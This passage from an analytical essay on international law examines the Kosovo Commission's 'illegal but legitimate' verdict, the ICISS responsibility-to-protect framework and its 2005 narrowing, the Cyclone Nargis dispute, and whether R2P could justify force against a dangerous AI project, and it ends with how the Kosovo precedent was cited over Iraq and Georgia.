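### Findings that strain the verdict

The Commission's own chapter on diplomacy makes it hard to accept that every diplomatic avenue had been exhausted. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that Serbia's president, Milan Milutinovic, told her on 20 February 1999 that the Serbs could accept the political terms on offer at Rambouillet. However, they refused to consider a NATO-led force in Kosovo. Late in the talks, the negotiators introduced an annex that would have let NATO troops move freely through all of Yugoslavia, partly at Belgrade's expense. A UN force with Russian troops might have eased Milosevic's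 fears, but the Commission found no sign that anyone had offered one. It attributed NATO's rigidity partly to concern for the alliance's credibility, weeks before its fiftieth anniversary. It thought some American officials already expected a war and wanted the talks mainly to unite the Kosovo Albanians and strengthen the case for bombing.

For these reasons the Commission found that the negotiations had not fully met the legal duty to seek a peaceful settlement. It still called diplomacy exhausted because it believed that no deal would have held. The Kosovo Albanians would not give up independence, Belgrade would not give up sovereignty, and few people trusted Milosevic to keep a promise. But the Commission said only that nobody could conclude that diplomacy would have ended the struggle. At most, it showed that the untried offers would probably have failed, which falls well short of showing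 that NATO had tried everything reasonable.

NATO did not ask the Security Council for authorization because it expected Russia and China to veto it. The Commission called such predictions "highly subjective and conjectural" and thought NATO should have explored what the objecting states might accept. Yet in its summary it also described Russia's rigid commitment to a veto as the major factor that forced NATO to act without a mandate. Both statements may be true, but NATO never tested Russia's position with a draft resolution.

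The NATO states also did not go to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. The Commission believed they stayed away because they would probably have failed to win two-thirds of the votes, since non-Western states objected so strongly to intervention of any kind. The Group of 77's statement of September 1999 suggests this was a sound guess. A resolution recommending force would also have stretched the procedure, which lets the Assembly recommend force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, because the Security Council had found only a threat to the peace.

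This weakens the case for NATO more than the Commission acknowledged. If the allies stayed away from the Assembly because they lacked the votes, the veto was not the only obstacle, although defenders of the war usually say that two obstructive governments kept the UN from doing what most of the world wanted. The Commission wrote that the decisive problem may have been the lack of a supportive consensus among states. It suggested that the UN would neither approve nor condemn the intervention in Kosovo, and it conceded that this made only "a weak case for bypassing the United Nations".

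The Commission also found that the bombing had not prevented massive ethnic cleansing, which NATO governments had said was its purpose. It called the war both a success and a failure. It counted liberation as the success, arguing that even a negotiated settlement would have left more than 90 percent of Kosovo's people under oppressive Yulgoslav rule, with Serbian police still in the province. That is a strong point about the result, but it changes the purpose of the war. The allies had told the Council that they were preventing a catastrophe, and had not asked for permission to end Serbian rule. The war also liberated only the majority. More than half of the Serbs in Kosovo left with the departing troops or were driven out later, and the Commission called the failure to stop this second wave of ethnic cleansing a major one.

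### The three threshold principles

The Commission wanted to help future governments judge other interventions, not only Kosovo. It set out three threshold principles, which any legitimate humanitarian intervention must satisfy, and eight contextual principles, which make an intervention more or less legitimate. People can apply them before or after a war, whether or not the UN has approved it. The Commission expected reasonable people to disagree about how the principles apply. It did not assess Kosovo against them one by one, but readers can work out most of that assessment from its other findings.

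An intervention must first have a valid trigger. The Commission allowed two: severe and sustained violations of human rights or humanitarian law, or the collapse of a state, with great suffering and risk for its people. Its example of a collapse was Somalia in the early 1990s. Kosovo meets the condition because of a decade of repression and the atrocities of 1998, but the timing is a difficulty. The Commission found that violence in the months before the bombing was considerably lower than in the previous summer and autumn, despite the massacre at Račak, and wrote that the case for war did not rest on the immediate scale of the catastrophe. NATO acted on what had already happened in Bosnia and Kosovo and on what it feared would come next, so even this model case of humanitarian intervention was partly preventive.

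One of the Commission's tests is that the overriding aim, in every phase, must be the direct protection of the victims. NATO's motives were mixed. Those the Commission lists include the wish to avoid another Bosnia and to show that the world would punish severe abuse, but also NATO's credibility after its earlier threats, its search for a role after the Cold War and European worries about mass migration. Mixed motives do not rule out an overriding one. The conduct of the war is harder to square with the test, because NATO flew its pilots high enough to keep them safe and so appeared, in the Commission's view, to value their lives above those of the civilians they had come to protect. Kosovo passes if "overriding" means the aim without which there would have been no war, but does less well if it means what commanders put first.

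The method must be "reasonably calculated to end the humanitarian catastrophe as rapidly as possible". It must also include measures to protect all civilians and avoid damage to civilian society, and it must not serve to punish the target government. NATO's Kosovo campaign has serious difficulty meeting these requirements. The Commission called it a major mistake to expect a short campaign to make Milosevic sign, and a serious misjudgment not to foresee that he would attack the Kosovo Albanians in response. Air power alone could not stop the killing and expulsions. When the first bombing failed, NATO began bombing bridges, power supplies and other civilian infrastructure in Serbia.

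Even if this condition concerns the plan and not the result, the Commission criticized the plan, writing that nobody had thought through "the implications of trying to stop ethnic cleansing from high altitudes". On a strict reading, then, the war that the Commission judged legitimate fails a condition that every legitimate intervention must meet. The summary of *The Kosovo Report* contains a softer version, under which an intervention needs only a reasonable chance of ending the catastrophe. Kosovo can pass that test, since Yugoslav forces left after eleven weeks. Anyone who borrows the principles should decide which version they mean, because the strict one would rule out many wars that the softer one would permit.

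### The eight contextual principles

The first contextual principle requires a serious attempt at a peaceful solution that would reliably end the abuse. NATO partly met this test at Rambouillet. Because the solution had to be reliable, it counts in the allies' favor that they had good reason to think Milosevic would not keep an agreement without foreign troops to enforce it, but the untried offers count against them.

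Under the next principle, an intervention without Security Council approval may still be legitimate if a permanent member has used its veto, or if the interveners reasonably expect a veto and an appeal to the General Assembly is not practical. The Commission suggested that when a veto is expected, a majority of two-thirds or more should in effect override it by finding that a humanitarian catastrophe is present or imminent. However, the Commission assigned this finding to "a coalition of the willing" and did not make clear whose votes count.

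If the two-thirds condition refers to all UN members, the Kosovo intervention falls far short. NATO's nineteen members were about a tenth of the UN, and they did not seek the others' support in the General Assembly, the one body where they could have done so. If it refers to the coalition, the condition is worthless, because governments that have decided to attack together already agree. Two-thirds of the Security Council would be a more sensible test, though the Commission did not propose it. The defeat of the Russian draft would not satisfy that test, because the Council made no finding about a catastrophe in that vote. The allies can also hardly say that an appeal to the Assembly was impractical if they avoided it mainly because they expected to lose.

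Before using force, states must have tried lesser measures without success, including sanctions, embargoes and unarmed observers, and must reasonably believe that further delay would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. NATO does fairly well on this test, because the arms embargo and the OSCE observers had failed to stop the fighting. But the Commission found that the observers had worked better than people remember. While they were there, violence against civilians fell significantly, many displaced people went home, and the winter disaster aid workers had feared did not happen. Western governments also talked for more than a year about cutting off the KLA's money and weapons without seriously trying to.

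An intervention needs collective support, shown by both a multilateral process of authorization and the participation of several countries. NATO does relatively well on this test because nineteen governments had to agree. The Commission did not say how independent of one another the participants must be, or whether an alliance may serve as its own authorizing body. The law does not allow an alliance to do so, but the principle concerns legitimacy, and requiring nineteen elected governments to agree is a stronger check than leaving the decision to one.

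Under one of the Commission's principles, no principal organ of the UN, above all the Security Council or the International Court of Justice, should have formally condemned the intervention. The Kosovo intervention passes because neither body had condemned it by the time the Commission finished its work. But passing proves little when members of the coalition can veto a Security Council resolution against it. The principle also gives a coalition a reason not to ask the General Assembly for support. If NATO had asked and lost the vote, the defeat would have looked much like a condemnation.

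The Commission said interveners must obey the laws of war even more strictly than in an ordinary war, including during any later occupation. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal had reviewed the bombing and advised against investigating it, while Amnesty International wanted the tribunal to investigate every credible allegation. The Commission accepted that there was no basis for charging individuals and thought NATO had selected its targets more carefully than anyone had in any previous air war, but it was still uneasy about much of the campaign. There was evidence that NATO had continued attacks on several bridges after realizing that civilians were there. NATO had also dropped cluster bombs in populated areas, leaving thousands of them unexploded, and fired about ten tons of depleted uranium ammunition.

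The Commission recommended never using cluster bombs in a humanitarian intervention and proposed a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions with tighter rules for such wars. NATO came close to complying with the existing laws of war, with some doubtful cases, but fell short of the higher standard the Commission wanted for humanitarian wars. The occupation raises further doubts, since some 40,000 soldiers failed to protect Kosovo's Serbs and Roma from revenge attacks.

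The Commission held that territorial and economic goals cannot justify an intervention, and that the interveners must be credibly willing to withdraw their troops and lift economic pressure as soon as the humanitarian aims allow. The Danish Institute of International Affairs, whose five criteria the Commission used as background, had asked for "disinterestedness", which is much harder to show. NATO wanted neither Kosovo's land nor its resources, so it meets the Commission's condition, but it would have struggled to show disinterestedness because the allies cared so much about the alliance's future.

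The last principle requires the interveners to commit enough resources after the war to sustain the population and rebuild the society quickly and humanely, for everyone in it, and forbids long punitive sanctions. More than 800,000 of the roughly 850,000 refugees had returned by November 1999, one of the fastest returns in modern history. The UN administration was much slower to establish itself. It lacked police and courts, and governments were late with the money they had promised. After the fall of Milosevic, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo wrote in its follow-up report, *Why Conditional Independence*, that the states that had intervened were responsible for preserving the legitimacy of the war through constructive follow-up. On this view, an intervention judged legitimate can lose its legitimacy if the coalition neglects the aftermath.

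### The plan to change the law

The Commission did not want "illegal but legitimate" to become a permanent category. It thought the gap between law and legitimacy would either discourage states from rescuing people or lead them to ignore the ban on force. It proposed closing the gap in three phases. Governments would first use the eleven principles as an informal framework. The General Assembly would then adopt them, in some modified form, as a Declaration on the Right and Responsibility of Humanitarian Intervention, and the Security Council would interpret the Charter to match. Finally, states would amend the Charter.

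The Commission proposed amending three articles of the UN Charter. Article 1 would list respect for human rights alongside peace and security among the UN's purposes. Article 24 would add fundamental human rights to the Council's responsibilities. Article 39 would let the Council act on a "serious violation of human rights" without having to describe it as a threat to international peace. The Commission also wanted to enlarge the Council and adjust the veto in extreme humanitarian crises, but it did not draft a rule for either.

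These amendments would not have solved the problem NATO faced in 1999. The Council already had the power to act on Kosovo and had found a threat to the peace. It lacked the agreement of Russia and China, and both would have kept their vetoes under the new wording. Only a change to the veto would have helped, and the Commission had the least to offer on that. It knew that any amendment would meet strong resistance, so it suggested reinterpretation instead, citing the accepted practice on abstentions.

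The Commission acknowledged that even a declaration would meet opposition. Many governments saw humanitarian intervention as a cover for Western power and did not want to give it a legal basis. Some of the governments that had fought over Kosovo were also reluctant, because a general rule might oblige them to act where they had no interest in acting. The Commission also doubted that any rule would lead states to treat equal cases equally. It predicted that states would intervene effectively only where doing so suited their interests and, above all, where there was no risk of a major war between nuclear powers.

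### Precedent and the objections in Johannesburg

The Commission worried about precedent throughout. It rejected the argument from implied authorization, partly because it feared that accepting it would lead to more vetoes. It was more alarmed by the idea that a group of "enlightened" states may bypass a deadlocked Council on its own moral authority. It warned that if Kosovo became a precedent for states to defy the Council whenever they thought it morally right, the Council would lose much of its power to keep the peace. The Commission also found it somewhat self-serving to cite the UN's failure in Bosnia as a reason to bypass the UN, because the NATO countries had helped cause that failure by refusing to support the UN effort there more vigorously.

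The Commission praised NATO for presenting the war as an exception rather than a doctrine. Like Vaughan Lowe, though, it expected other states, and especially other regional organizations, to cite the war anyway. NATO could in theory have promised never to repeat such a war, but that would have amounted to disowning this one. The Commission called Kosovo "a contested precedent" whose weight would depend partly on whether the province ended up stable and humanely governed. It advised future interveners that the main lesson of the war was skepticism and caution.

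The sharpest criticism came at a seminar in Johannesburg in August 2000, just before the Commission's last meeting. Nelson Mandela opened it by complaining of double standards. While NATO was preparing to act in Kosovo, he said, Sierra Leone seemed forsaken. Nigeria had sent troops there under a West African peacekeeping mandate, but the weapons, money and intelligence that Western powers had promised never arrived. Mandela wanted outside powers to do more for Africa, but most of the African and other non-Western participants wanted protection from them, defended sovereignty and described the new doctrine as a tool of the West. Participants also argued that a set of principles for intervention would give powerful states more discretion to use force and weaken international law and the UN.

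The Commission took both complaints seriously. It admitted that many non-Europeans saw the war as further proof that European lives counted for more. It supported a standing UN army that could rescue people anywhere, though it conceded that the political obstacles were enormous. It answered the fear that principles would license intervention by arguing that states were generally too slow rather than too eager to stop atrocities, and that written conditions would restrain great powers better than having none.

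That reply works only if someone other than the great powers applies the conditions. The Commission wrote that, when the Council withholds permission, the principles should guide national governments in deciding whether to join an intervention. It named no outside body that could stop them if they judged wrongly. The participants in Johannesburg had little reason to be reassured, because the governments most likely to use the principles would also decide whether they had met them.

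## 2000 to 2005: The responsibility to protect and the return to the Security Council

The Commission wanted the General Assembly to turn its principles into a declaration, but most of the Assembly's members had already rejected a right of humanitarian intervention. In April 2000, six months before the Commission reported, leaders of the Group of 77 met in Havana. The group had 133 members (Grogg and Acosta, 2000, *G-77 Summit Stresses South-South Cooperation*), well over half of the Assembly. The leaders' *Declaration of the South Summit* (2000) repeated their foreign ministers' rejection of "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" and found no legal basis for it in the Charter or in the general principles of international law. They held that even humanitarian aid should come only at the host state's request or with its approval. They also expressed concern about El-Shifa, a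 pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States had destroyed with missiles in 1998 on suspicion that it made an ingredient for chemical weapons.

Many of these governments objected mainly to outsiders making the decision. In the same year, African states gave their new union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Ban Ki-moon, Annan's successor, later praised this step in his 2009 report to the UN General Assembly, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*. The members of the African Union had consented in advance, and only their own assembly of governments could order an intervention.

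### Sovereignty as responsibility

Canada responded to Annan's appeals by setting up another commission, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), in September 2000. Gareth Evans and the Algerian diplomat Mohamed Sahnoun chaired it, and Michael Ignatieff, who had just served on the Kosovo Commission, was one of the ten other members. The commissioners consulted more than 200 people at meetings in twelve cities, including Beijing, Cairo and New Delhi. They agreed unanimously on the text of their report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), although some wanted more freedom to act without the Security Council and others wanted less.

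ICISS replaced the phrase "right to intervene" with "responsibility to protect". Its members thought the old phrase put the claims of the intervening states ahead of the needs of the victims, ignored prevention and rebuilding, and made anyone who objected look anti-humanitarian. They based the new one on an idea that the UN official Francis Deng and his colleagues had been developing, that sovereignty is itself a responsibility. On this view, a government must keep its people safe, and it is accountable for this to its citizens and, through the UN, to other states. If it is unwilling or unable to protect them, or is itself attacking them, the responsibility passes to other states. ICISS added, in a single clause, that the responsibility also passes to other states when actions in one state directly threaten people outside it.

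ICISS admitted that the new language left open who may use force and when, so it set six criteria: right authority, just cause, right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects.

ICISS defined just cause as "large scale loss of life, actual or apprehended", or large-scale ethnic cleansing, but gave no figure for "large scale". Deaths that result from a state's neglect or inability to act count even if nobody intended them. Its examples include "overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes" in which many people are dying or may die and the government cannot or will not cope or call for help. ICISS excluded systematic racial discrimination, the imprisonment of political opponents and the overthrow of elected governments, which it thought could justify sanctions but not an invasion to protect people. This threshold is narrower than the Commission's, which covered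 severe human rights violations in general, but it includes natural disasters, which the Commission had not mentioned.

The word "apprehended" allows states to act before anyone has died. ICISS thought it morally untenable to make them wait until a genocide had begun. But it required clear evidence that the killing was likely and imminent, and it struggled to say who should provide that evidence. Many people had suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross, which refused because it must stay out of political decisions so that it can work everywhere. ICISS settled for reports from UN agencies and other credible organizations, and for fact-finding missions sent by the Security Council or the Secretary-General.

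The remaining tests resemble the Commission's principles, but some are easier to apply. Last resort does not require states to have tried every peaceful option if they have reasonable grounds to believe the untried ones would have failed. NATO's conduct at Rambouillet looks better by this standard than by the claim that it had exhausted diplomacy. Right intention allows mixed motives but forbids going to war to change borders or to overthrow a government as an end in itself. Proportional means limits intervening states to the least force that will protect the victims.

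The "reasonable prospects" test is the hardest to meet for any state that wants to confront a great power. An attack fails the test if its consequences are likely to be worse than those of doing nothing, or if it sets off a larger war. ICISS concluded that this would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council or other major power. It accepted this double standard, arguing that states should still rescue people where they can, even if they cannot do so everywhere.

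### If the Council will not act

ICISS considered the Security Council the best body to authorize force and wanted states always to ask it first, which NATO had not done in 1999. It also proposed that the permanent members agree not to veto an intervention to protect civilians that had majority support, unless their own vital interests were at stake. It observed that states that insist on keeping their veto are in a weak position to claim a right to act because another state has used its own, a criticism that applied to three of the governments that bombed Yugoslavia.

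If the Council refused or took too long, ICISS suggested going to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. It expected that the required two-thirds majority would rarely be available, but thought there "might just conceivably" have been one for Kosovo. The Kosovo Commission believed NATO would probably have lost the vote. ICISS also suggested that a regional organization could act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards, as West African states had done in Liberia and Sierra Leone. That option would not have covered NATO, because Yugoslavia was not a member.

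ICISS neither permitted nor clearly condemned wars by coalitions that had no approval from any of these bodies. It thought governments would never agree on a doctrine that accepted such wars, but it asked whether international order suffers more when states bypass the Council or when the Council stands by during a slaughter. It also warned the Council that if it failed to act in an extreme case, states would probably act anyway, perhaps for bad reasons and without restraint. If a coalition met all the other criteria and the world judged its intervention a success, ICISS added, the UN's reputation might suffer lasting damage.

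These warnings leave open the possibility of another intervention like the one in Kosovo without endorsing it. They were meant to push the Council to act, but a government planning an unauthorized attack could cite them as a sign that it would be forgiven if the attack succeeded.

### What governments accepted in 2005

Two UN reports, in 2004 and 2005, took up the idea of a responsibility to protect (R2P). The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* notes that neither report claimed a basis for force other than Security Council authorization. About 150 heads of state and government then endorsed R2P at a summit in September 2005, and the United Nations General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* sets out the doctrine in two paragraphs.

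In paragraph 138 of the 2005 World Summit Outcome, each state accepts a responsibility to prevent genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and to protect its population from them. In paragraph 139, governments also accept a responsibility to help protect populations from these crimes by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. If those means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their people, governments are "prepared to take collective action" promptly and decisively through the Security Council, in accordance with the Charter and "on a case-by-case basis".

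Much of what ICISS had proposed is missing from these paragraphs.

| Subject | 2001 report | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that can justify force | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, including deaths from state neglect | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity |
| Natural and environmental catastrophes | Covered if the government cannot or will not cope | No mention |
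| Harm that has not yet happened | Force allowed on clear evidence that mass killing is imminent | A duty to prevent the four crimes, but nothing specific on anticipatory force |
| People at risk | Mainly people inside the state; one clause on people outside it | Each state's own "populations" |
| Failure by the government | "Unwilling or unable" to protect | "Manifestly fail" to protect |
| Authority | The Council first, then possibly the General Assembly or a regional organization | The Council, case by case |
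| Veto | Restraint unless vital interests are at stake | No mention |
| Further tests for force | Right intention, last resort, proportional means, reasonable prospects | Peaceful means must be inadequate |
| Afterwards | A responsibility to rebuild | No mention |

Governments also chose their words carefully, accepting a "responsibility" to use peaceful means but saying only that they were "prepared" to use force. The text gave the Council no new power, since it could already authorize force under Chapter VII, and did not firmly oblige it to use the power it had. If governments had adopted these paragraphs before 1999, NATO would have faced the same expected vetoes, and its war would have been just as illegal.

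Annan had asked for criteria to help governments agree on when to intervene, but without the tests, the 2005 text contained almost none. It also contained no agreed standard for judging how an authorized coalition used its mandate, which mattered in Libya in 2011.

Ban made the narrow reading explicit in his 2009 report for the United Nations, writing that R2P "does not alter, indeed it reinforces" the duty to refrain from force except in conformity with the Charter. He mentioned Uniting for Peace as a procedure still open to the General Assembly, but held that coercive measures under Chapter VII needed the Council's authorization. The Commission had hoped to close the gap between law and legitimacy by changing the law, but governments wrote a doctrine that fitted the existing law, so the gap remained.

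### Cyclone Nargis

In early May 2008 a cyclone struck the Irrawaddy delta in Myanmar. About 140,000 people died, and at least 1.5 million more were badly affected. *Testing Boundaries* (Junk 2015) describes how the military government held back visas for foreign aid workers, seized two air deliveries from the World Food Programme and deported a search-and-rescue team from Qatar. Myanmar's leaders were preparing a constitutional referendum and feared foreign influence.

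On 7 May the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the Security Council invoke R2P and impose aid deliveries on the government. France's UN ambassador suggested that France could send men, since its navy would soon be off the coast. Lloyd Axworthy, who had initiated ICISS as Canada's foreign minister, saw no moral difference between killing innocent people with a machete and letting them starve or die of cholera when help was available. Ramesh Thakur, a member of ICISS, pointed out that its 2001 report had listed natural catastrophes among the grounds for intervention.

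The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reported in *Cyclone Nargis and the Responsibility to Protect* (2008) that an academic went further, arguing that Western states should use R2P to bypass the Council and be ready to fight their way into Myanmar, as NATO had fought its way into Kosovo. No government proposed this, but within about a week a doctrine that governments had tied to the Council was being used as a reason to bypass it.

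China rejected Kouchner's proposal, arguing that R2P did not apply to natural disasters and that the cyclone did not threaten international peace. Its representative compared Myanmar's response with France's handling of its 2003 heatwave, which by some estimates killed 11,000 people. Russia and South Africa wanted to leave the matter to the region. Britain agreed with China about the scope of R2P, although its foreign secretary said that all the UN's instruments should be available. The United States avoided the term but considered airdropping aid without Myanmar's consent. Junk shows that Western governments could press hard for access without citing R2P, and that most preferred not to cite it.

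Evans had co-chaired the commission that put natural catastrophes on the list, but he too was wary of Kouchner's argument. In *Facing Up to Our Responsibilities*, Evans (2008) warned that support for R2P in the global South would "simply evaporate" if people came to think it allowed military force for anything except mass atrocities. However, he thought the generals' response to the cyclone might qualify as an atrocity and so trigger R2P. The definition of crimes against humanity includes "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering, and denying relief to hundreds of thousands of people in danger of death could be such an act.

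The Asia Pacific Centre called this argument tenuous. A crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the government was not attacking the people of the delta. It was letting in some aid, and the Centre saw no evidence of widespread intent to cause suffering. Edward Luck, the UN's special adviser on R2P, called invoking the doctrine at that point a "misapplication". Evans was right that a government can kill people by withholding help, but the Centre had the better reading of the law on the facts known in mid-May.

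The proposal also achieved little in the Council. France ended up asking for a briefing by the UN's head of humanitarian affairs, which it got, and a statement calling for unhindered access, which the Council refused. The Asia Pacific Centre believed that Kouchner had hardened the positions of China, Indonesia and Vietnam and made an agreement on aid less likely. Brookings' *The Burma Cyclone and the Responsibility to Protect* reports that some supporters of R2P thought Kouchner had helped by acting as the "bad cop" and pushing the generals to cooperate with the UN and Myanmar's Southeast Asian neighbors. Both effects are possible, and they are hard to separate.

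The dispute did settle how governments read the doctrine. Junk finds that governments later cited Myanmar mainly as an example of how not to use R2P. In his 2009 report, Ban limited R2P to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise". He warned that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement and make the concept useless in practice.

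### Whether R2P can reach an AI project

The 2001 wording comes close to covering a dangerous AI project. A government that lets a laboratory build a system that could kill people on a vast scale is arguably guilty of neglect. Neglect is enough to meet the trigger, and the deaths need only be feared. The clause about people outside the state fits even better, because most of the potential victims would live in other countries.

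But ICISS never developed that clause. In their foreword, the chairs described the report as guidance for protecting people at risk in another state, and they left a state's response to attacks on its own nationals to the law of self-defense. A coalition striking an AI project would be trying to protect both its own nationals and people in other states, and it would still have no armed attack on which to base a claim of self-defense.

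The 2001 standard of evidence would be another obstacle. Before the genocide in Rwanda, UN officials and some permanent members of the Council knew that people connected to the government were planning it. An uncontrolled AI might cause a catastrophe that nobody had planned, and experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. A coalition would therefore have trouble producing clear evidence that a disaster was imminent. Even if it could, the test of reasonable prospects would probably rule out an attack on the United States or China.

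The 2005 wording excludes almost every such case. Recklessly building a dangerous machine is not genocide or ethnic cleansing. It is also not a war crime if there is no war, or a crime against humanity unless it is part of a knowing attack on civilians. When Myanmar's generals obstructed aid to people who were already dying, most governments still did not accept that R2P applied. The case for applying it to a laboratory whose staff hope to do good would be much weaker. If a government used AI to commit one of the four crimes, R2P would apply because of the crime, regardless of the tools used.

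The closest attempt to apply the logic of R2P to a dangerous technology concerned weapons of mass destruction. In *A Duty to Prevent*, Feinstein and Slaughter (2004), worried about terrorists and rogue states with such weapons, argued that states must act together to prevent security disasters as well as humanitarian ones, even if that means violating sovereignty. In *The duty to prevent*, Slaughter compared a state planning an attack to police officers, who need a warrant to search a house. She placed the duty above all on the Security Council, so this extension of R2P also leads back to the Council.

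Evans shared their concern about these weapons but was uncomfortable with the link to R2P, as the title of his reply, *Uneasy Bedfellows* (2004), suggests. Crisis Group, which he then led, had published an essay calling the two problems "conceptually and practically distinct". Force against countries acquiring such weapons raises the question of how far a state may go to defend itself, whereas R2P is about protecting other peoples. Ban recalled that the leaders who agreed on R2P at the 2005 World Summit could not agree on any language about the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

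No scholar appears to have proposed extending R2P itself to AI or to global catastrophic risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, instead derives a duty to regulate AI from human rights law and the precautionary principle. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that a bad enough worst case can justify regulation without conclusive evidence. That standard is sensible for regulation, since a government can repeal an unnecessary rule, but it is much harder to defend for bombing another country. A state's duty to regulate its own laboratories also does not give other states a right to attack those laboratories if it fails to regulate them.

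The idea of sovereignty as responsibility is easier to apply to AI. ICISS wrote that sovereignty brings external duties as well as internal ones. This supports demanding that a government control an AI project that endangers its neighbors, and pressuring it if it refuses. The tests of right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects can also apply. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the chairs of ICISS wrote that these four tests seemed to apply to military action against terrorists, although the rest of their framework did not. A coalition planning a strike on an AI project could follow the same tests, but it would have to find its just cause and its authority outside the ICISS framework.

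Governments could also add to the list of crimes, as Ban's wording allows. If they added the reckless development of AI and changed nothing else, any use of force would still need the Security Council's approval, which any permanent member could veto.

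## 2003 to 2022: Later uses of the Kosovo precedent and the objection of abuse

Governments tied R2P to the Security Council in 2005, but a state could still go to war without the Council's approval and cite Kosovo as a precedent. The abuse objection is that once some unauthorized attacks count as legitimate, states with other motives will claim that theirs are legitimate too. The Commission had expected this in 2000. The objection combines two separate predictions: that states will borrow the argument, and that borrowing it will help them go to war, either by leading them into wars they would otherwise have avoided or by reducing opposition to the wars they fight.

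The phrase "Kosovo precedent" can refer to NATO's 1999 war, as a precedent about force. It can also refer to the events of February 2008, when Kosovo declared independence and most Western governments recognized it without Serbia's consent, as a precedent about secession. Russian leaders have switched freely between the two meanings.

### Iraq, 2003

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, with Britain and Australia, to remove a government that they said was hiding weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Britain had wanted a new Council resolution but gave up after France said it would veto one. The three governments relied on earlier resolutions, as Ku shows in *Legitimacy as an Assessment of Existing Legal Standards* (2006), and none of them rested its legal case on Kosovo. Resolution 678 had authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Resolution 687 had made disarmament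 a condition of the ceasefire in 1991, and Resolution 1441 had given Iraq a last chance to comply in 2002. They argued that Iraq had not complied, so the old permission to use force still applied.

France had made a similar argument over Kosovo, though it had no earlier permission to revive. The Americans and British had already used the argument to defend their bombing of Iraq in December 1998, three months before NATO attacked Yugoslavia, so they did not learn it from Kosovo. Australia's government lawyers took it furthest, holding that the permission would lapse only if the Council passed a resolution requiring states to refrain from force. The United States or Britain could have vetoed any such resolution.

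Kosovo came into the debate mostly through commentators. In *How Bush Can Save International Law, Not Sacrifice It*, the American columnist Stuart Taylor listed it among dozens of theoretically illegal attacks that he thought had invalidated the Charter's limits on force. Anne-Marie Slaughter made a more careful argument, which drew far more attention. In early March 2003 she said in *International Law Expert Says U.S. Should Delay an Iraq Attack* (Slaughter and Gwertzman) that eight in ten international lawyers would consider an invasion illegal without solid Council authorization. On the eve of the war she wrote in *The New York Times* that the Bush administration had started on a course that "could be called 'illegal but legitimate'", and that it might win the UN's approval afterwards. She was then president of the American Society of International Law, and O'Connell recalls in *Iraq*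 (2004) that the argument set off a great debate when she repeated it in her address to the society's annual meeting.

Slaughter set three tests for the war's legitimacy: whether the coalition found weapons of mass destruction, whether Iraqis welcomed its troops, and whether it returned to the UN as soon as possible after the fighting. Nobody could apply these tests until after the invasion. A government could therefore go to war promising to pass them, and its critics could not yet show that it had failed them.

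A year later Slaughter found that the coalition had not fully met any of her tests. The title of her paper to the Society, *The Use of Force in Iraq* (2004), ends in "Illegal and Illegitimate". The inspectors had found no weapons. She thought most Iraqis were glad to be rid of Saddam Hussein, but resistance to the occupation was strong and growing, and the Americans went back to the UN only when they needed help with a political settlement. She concluded that the governments that had asked for more evidence and more time for inspections had been right. She wrote that the United States had "offered the world a false warrant", and that police may not search people on a false warrant even if they eventually find evidence of a crime. This is a better principle than her first test of 2003, which a lucky discovery would have satisfied even if the earlier evidence had been thin.

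Her revised position still leaves room for abuse. She wanted states to wait if they could not win over most of the Council or if a permanent member vetoed the war, but she made an exception for vetoes cast plainly for opposing political ends. Governments that want a war usually believe that a veto blocking it was cast for such ends.

After the coalition failed to find the weapons, defenders of the war relied more on the cruelty of Saddam's rule to justify it. In Carnegie Council's 2005 debate *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, the philosopher Fernando Tesón called the invasion a humanitarian intervention because it rid the world of a dictator. Kenneth Roth, the head of Human Rights Watch, disagreed and said that the attempt to justify the war in humanitarian terms had given intervention a bad name. Roth was right by the Commission's standards, because Saddam was not committing mass murder in March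 2003 and protecting Iraqis was not the coalition's overriding aim. Saddam had committed mass murder in the late 1980s and in 1991, when an intervention might well have met the threshold.

CounterPunch's *After Iraq, Does the UN War Prevention System Have a Future* (2003) preferred the Commission's verdict that the Kosovo war was "illegal but legitimate" to attempts to call the war legal, but acknowledged the "troublesome elasticity" of the idea. In the case of Iraq, the idea stretched from rescue to prevention. A FindLaw commentary warned that if fighting a common threat that would cause great suffering counts as humanitarian, the result may be "boundless unilateral action". A government alarmed by a foreign AI project could use the same argument to justify force against it.

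### Georgia, 2008

Russia had opposed the Kosovo war, and until 2008 it also opposed unilateral secession. It supported the separatists in South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s, but did not recognize either as a state. In August 2008, after skirmishes with the South Ossetians, Georgia tried to retake South Ossetia by force. Russia sent its army in, defeated the Georgians and recognized both regions as independent within the month.

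*The 'Kosovo Precedent'* (Ingimundarson 2022) traces how Russia's arguments changed. At first Moscow distanced its actions from the Kosovo precedent and stressed its own record as a peacekeeper. It then adopted the language of R2P. President Dmitry Medvedev accused Georgia of trying to take South Ossetia "at the price of exterminating a whole people". When Western governments replied that Kosovo was a special case, Russia answered that South Ossetia and Abkhazia were special cases too. Vaughan Lowe had predicted this reply in 2000.

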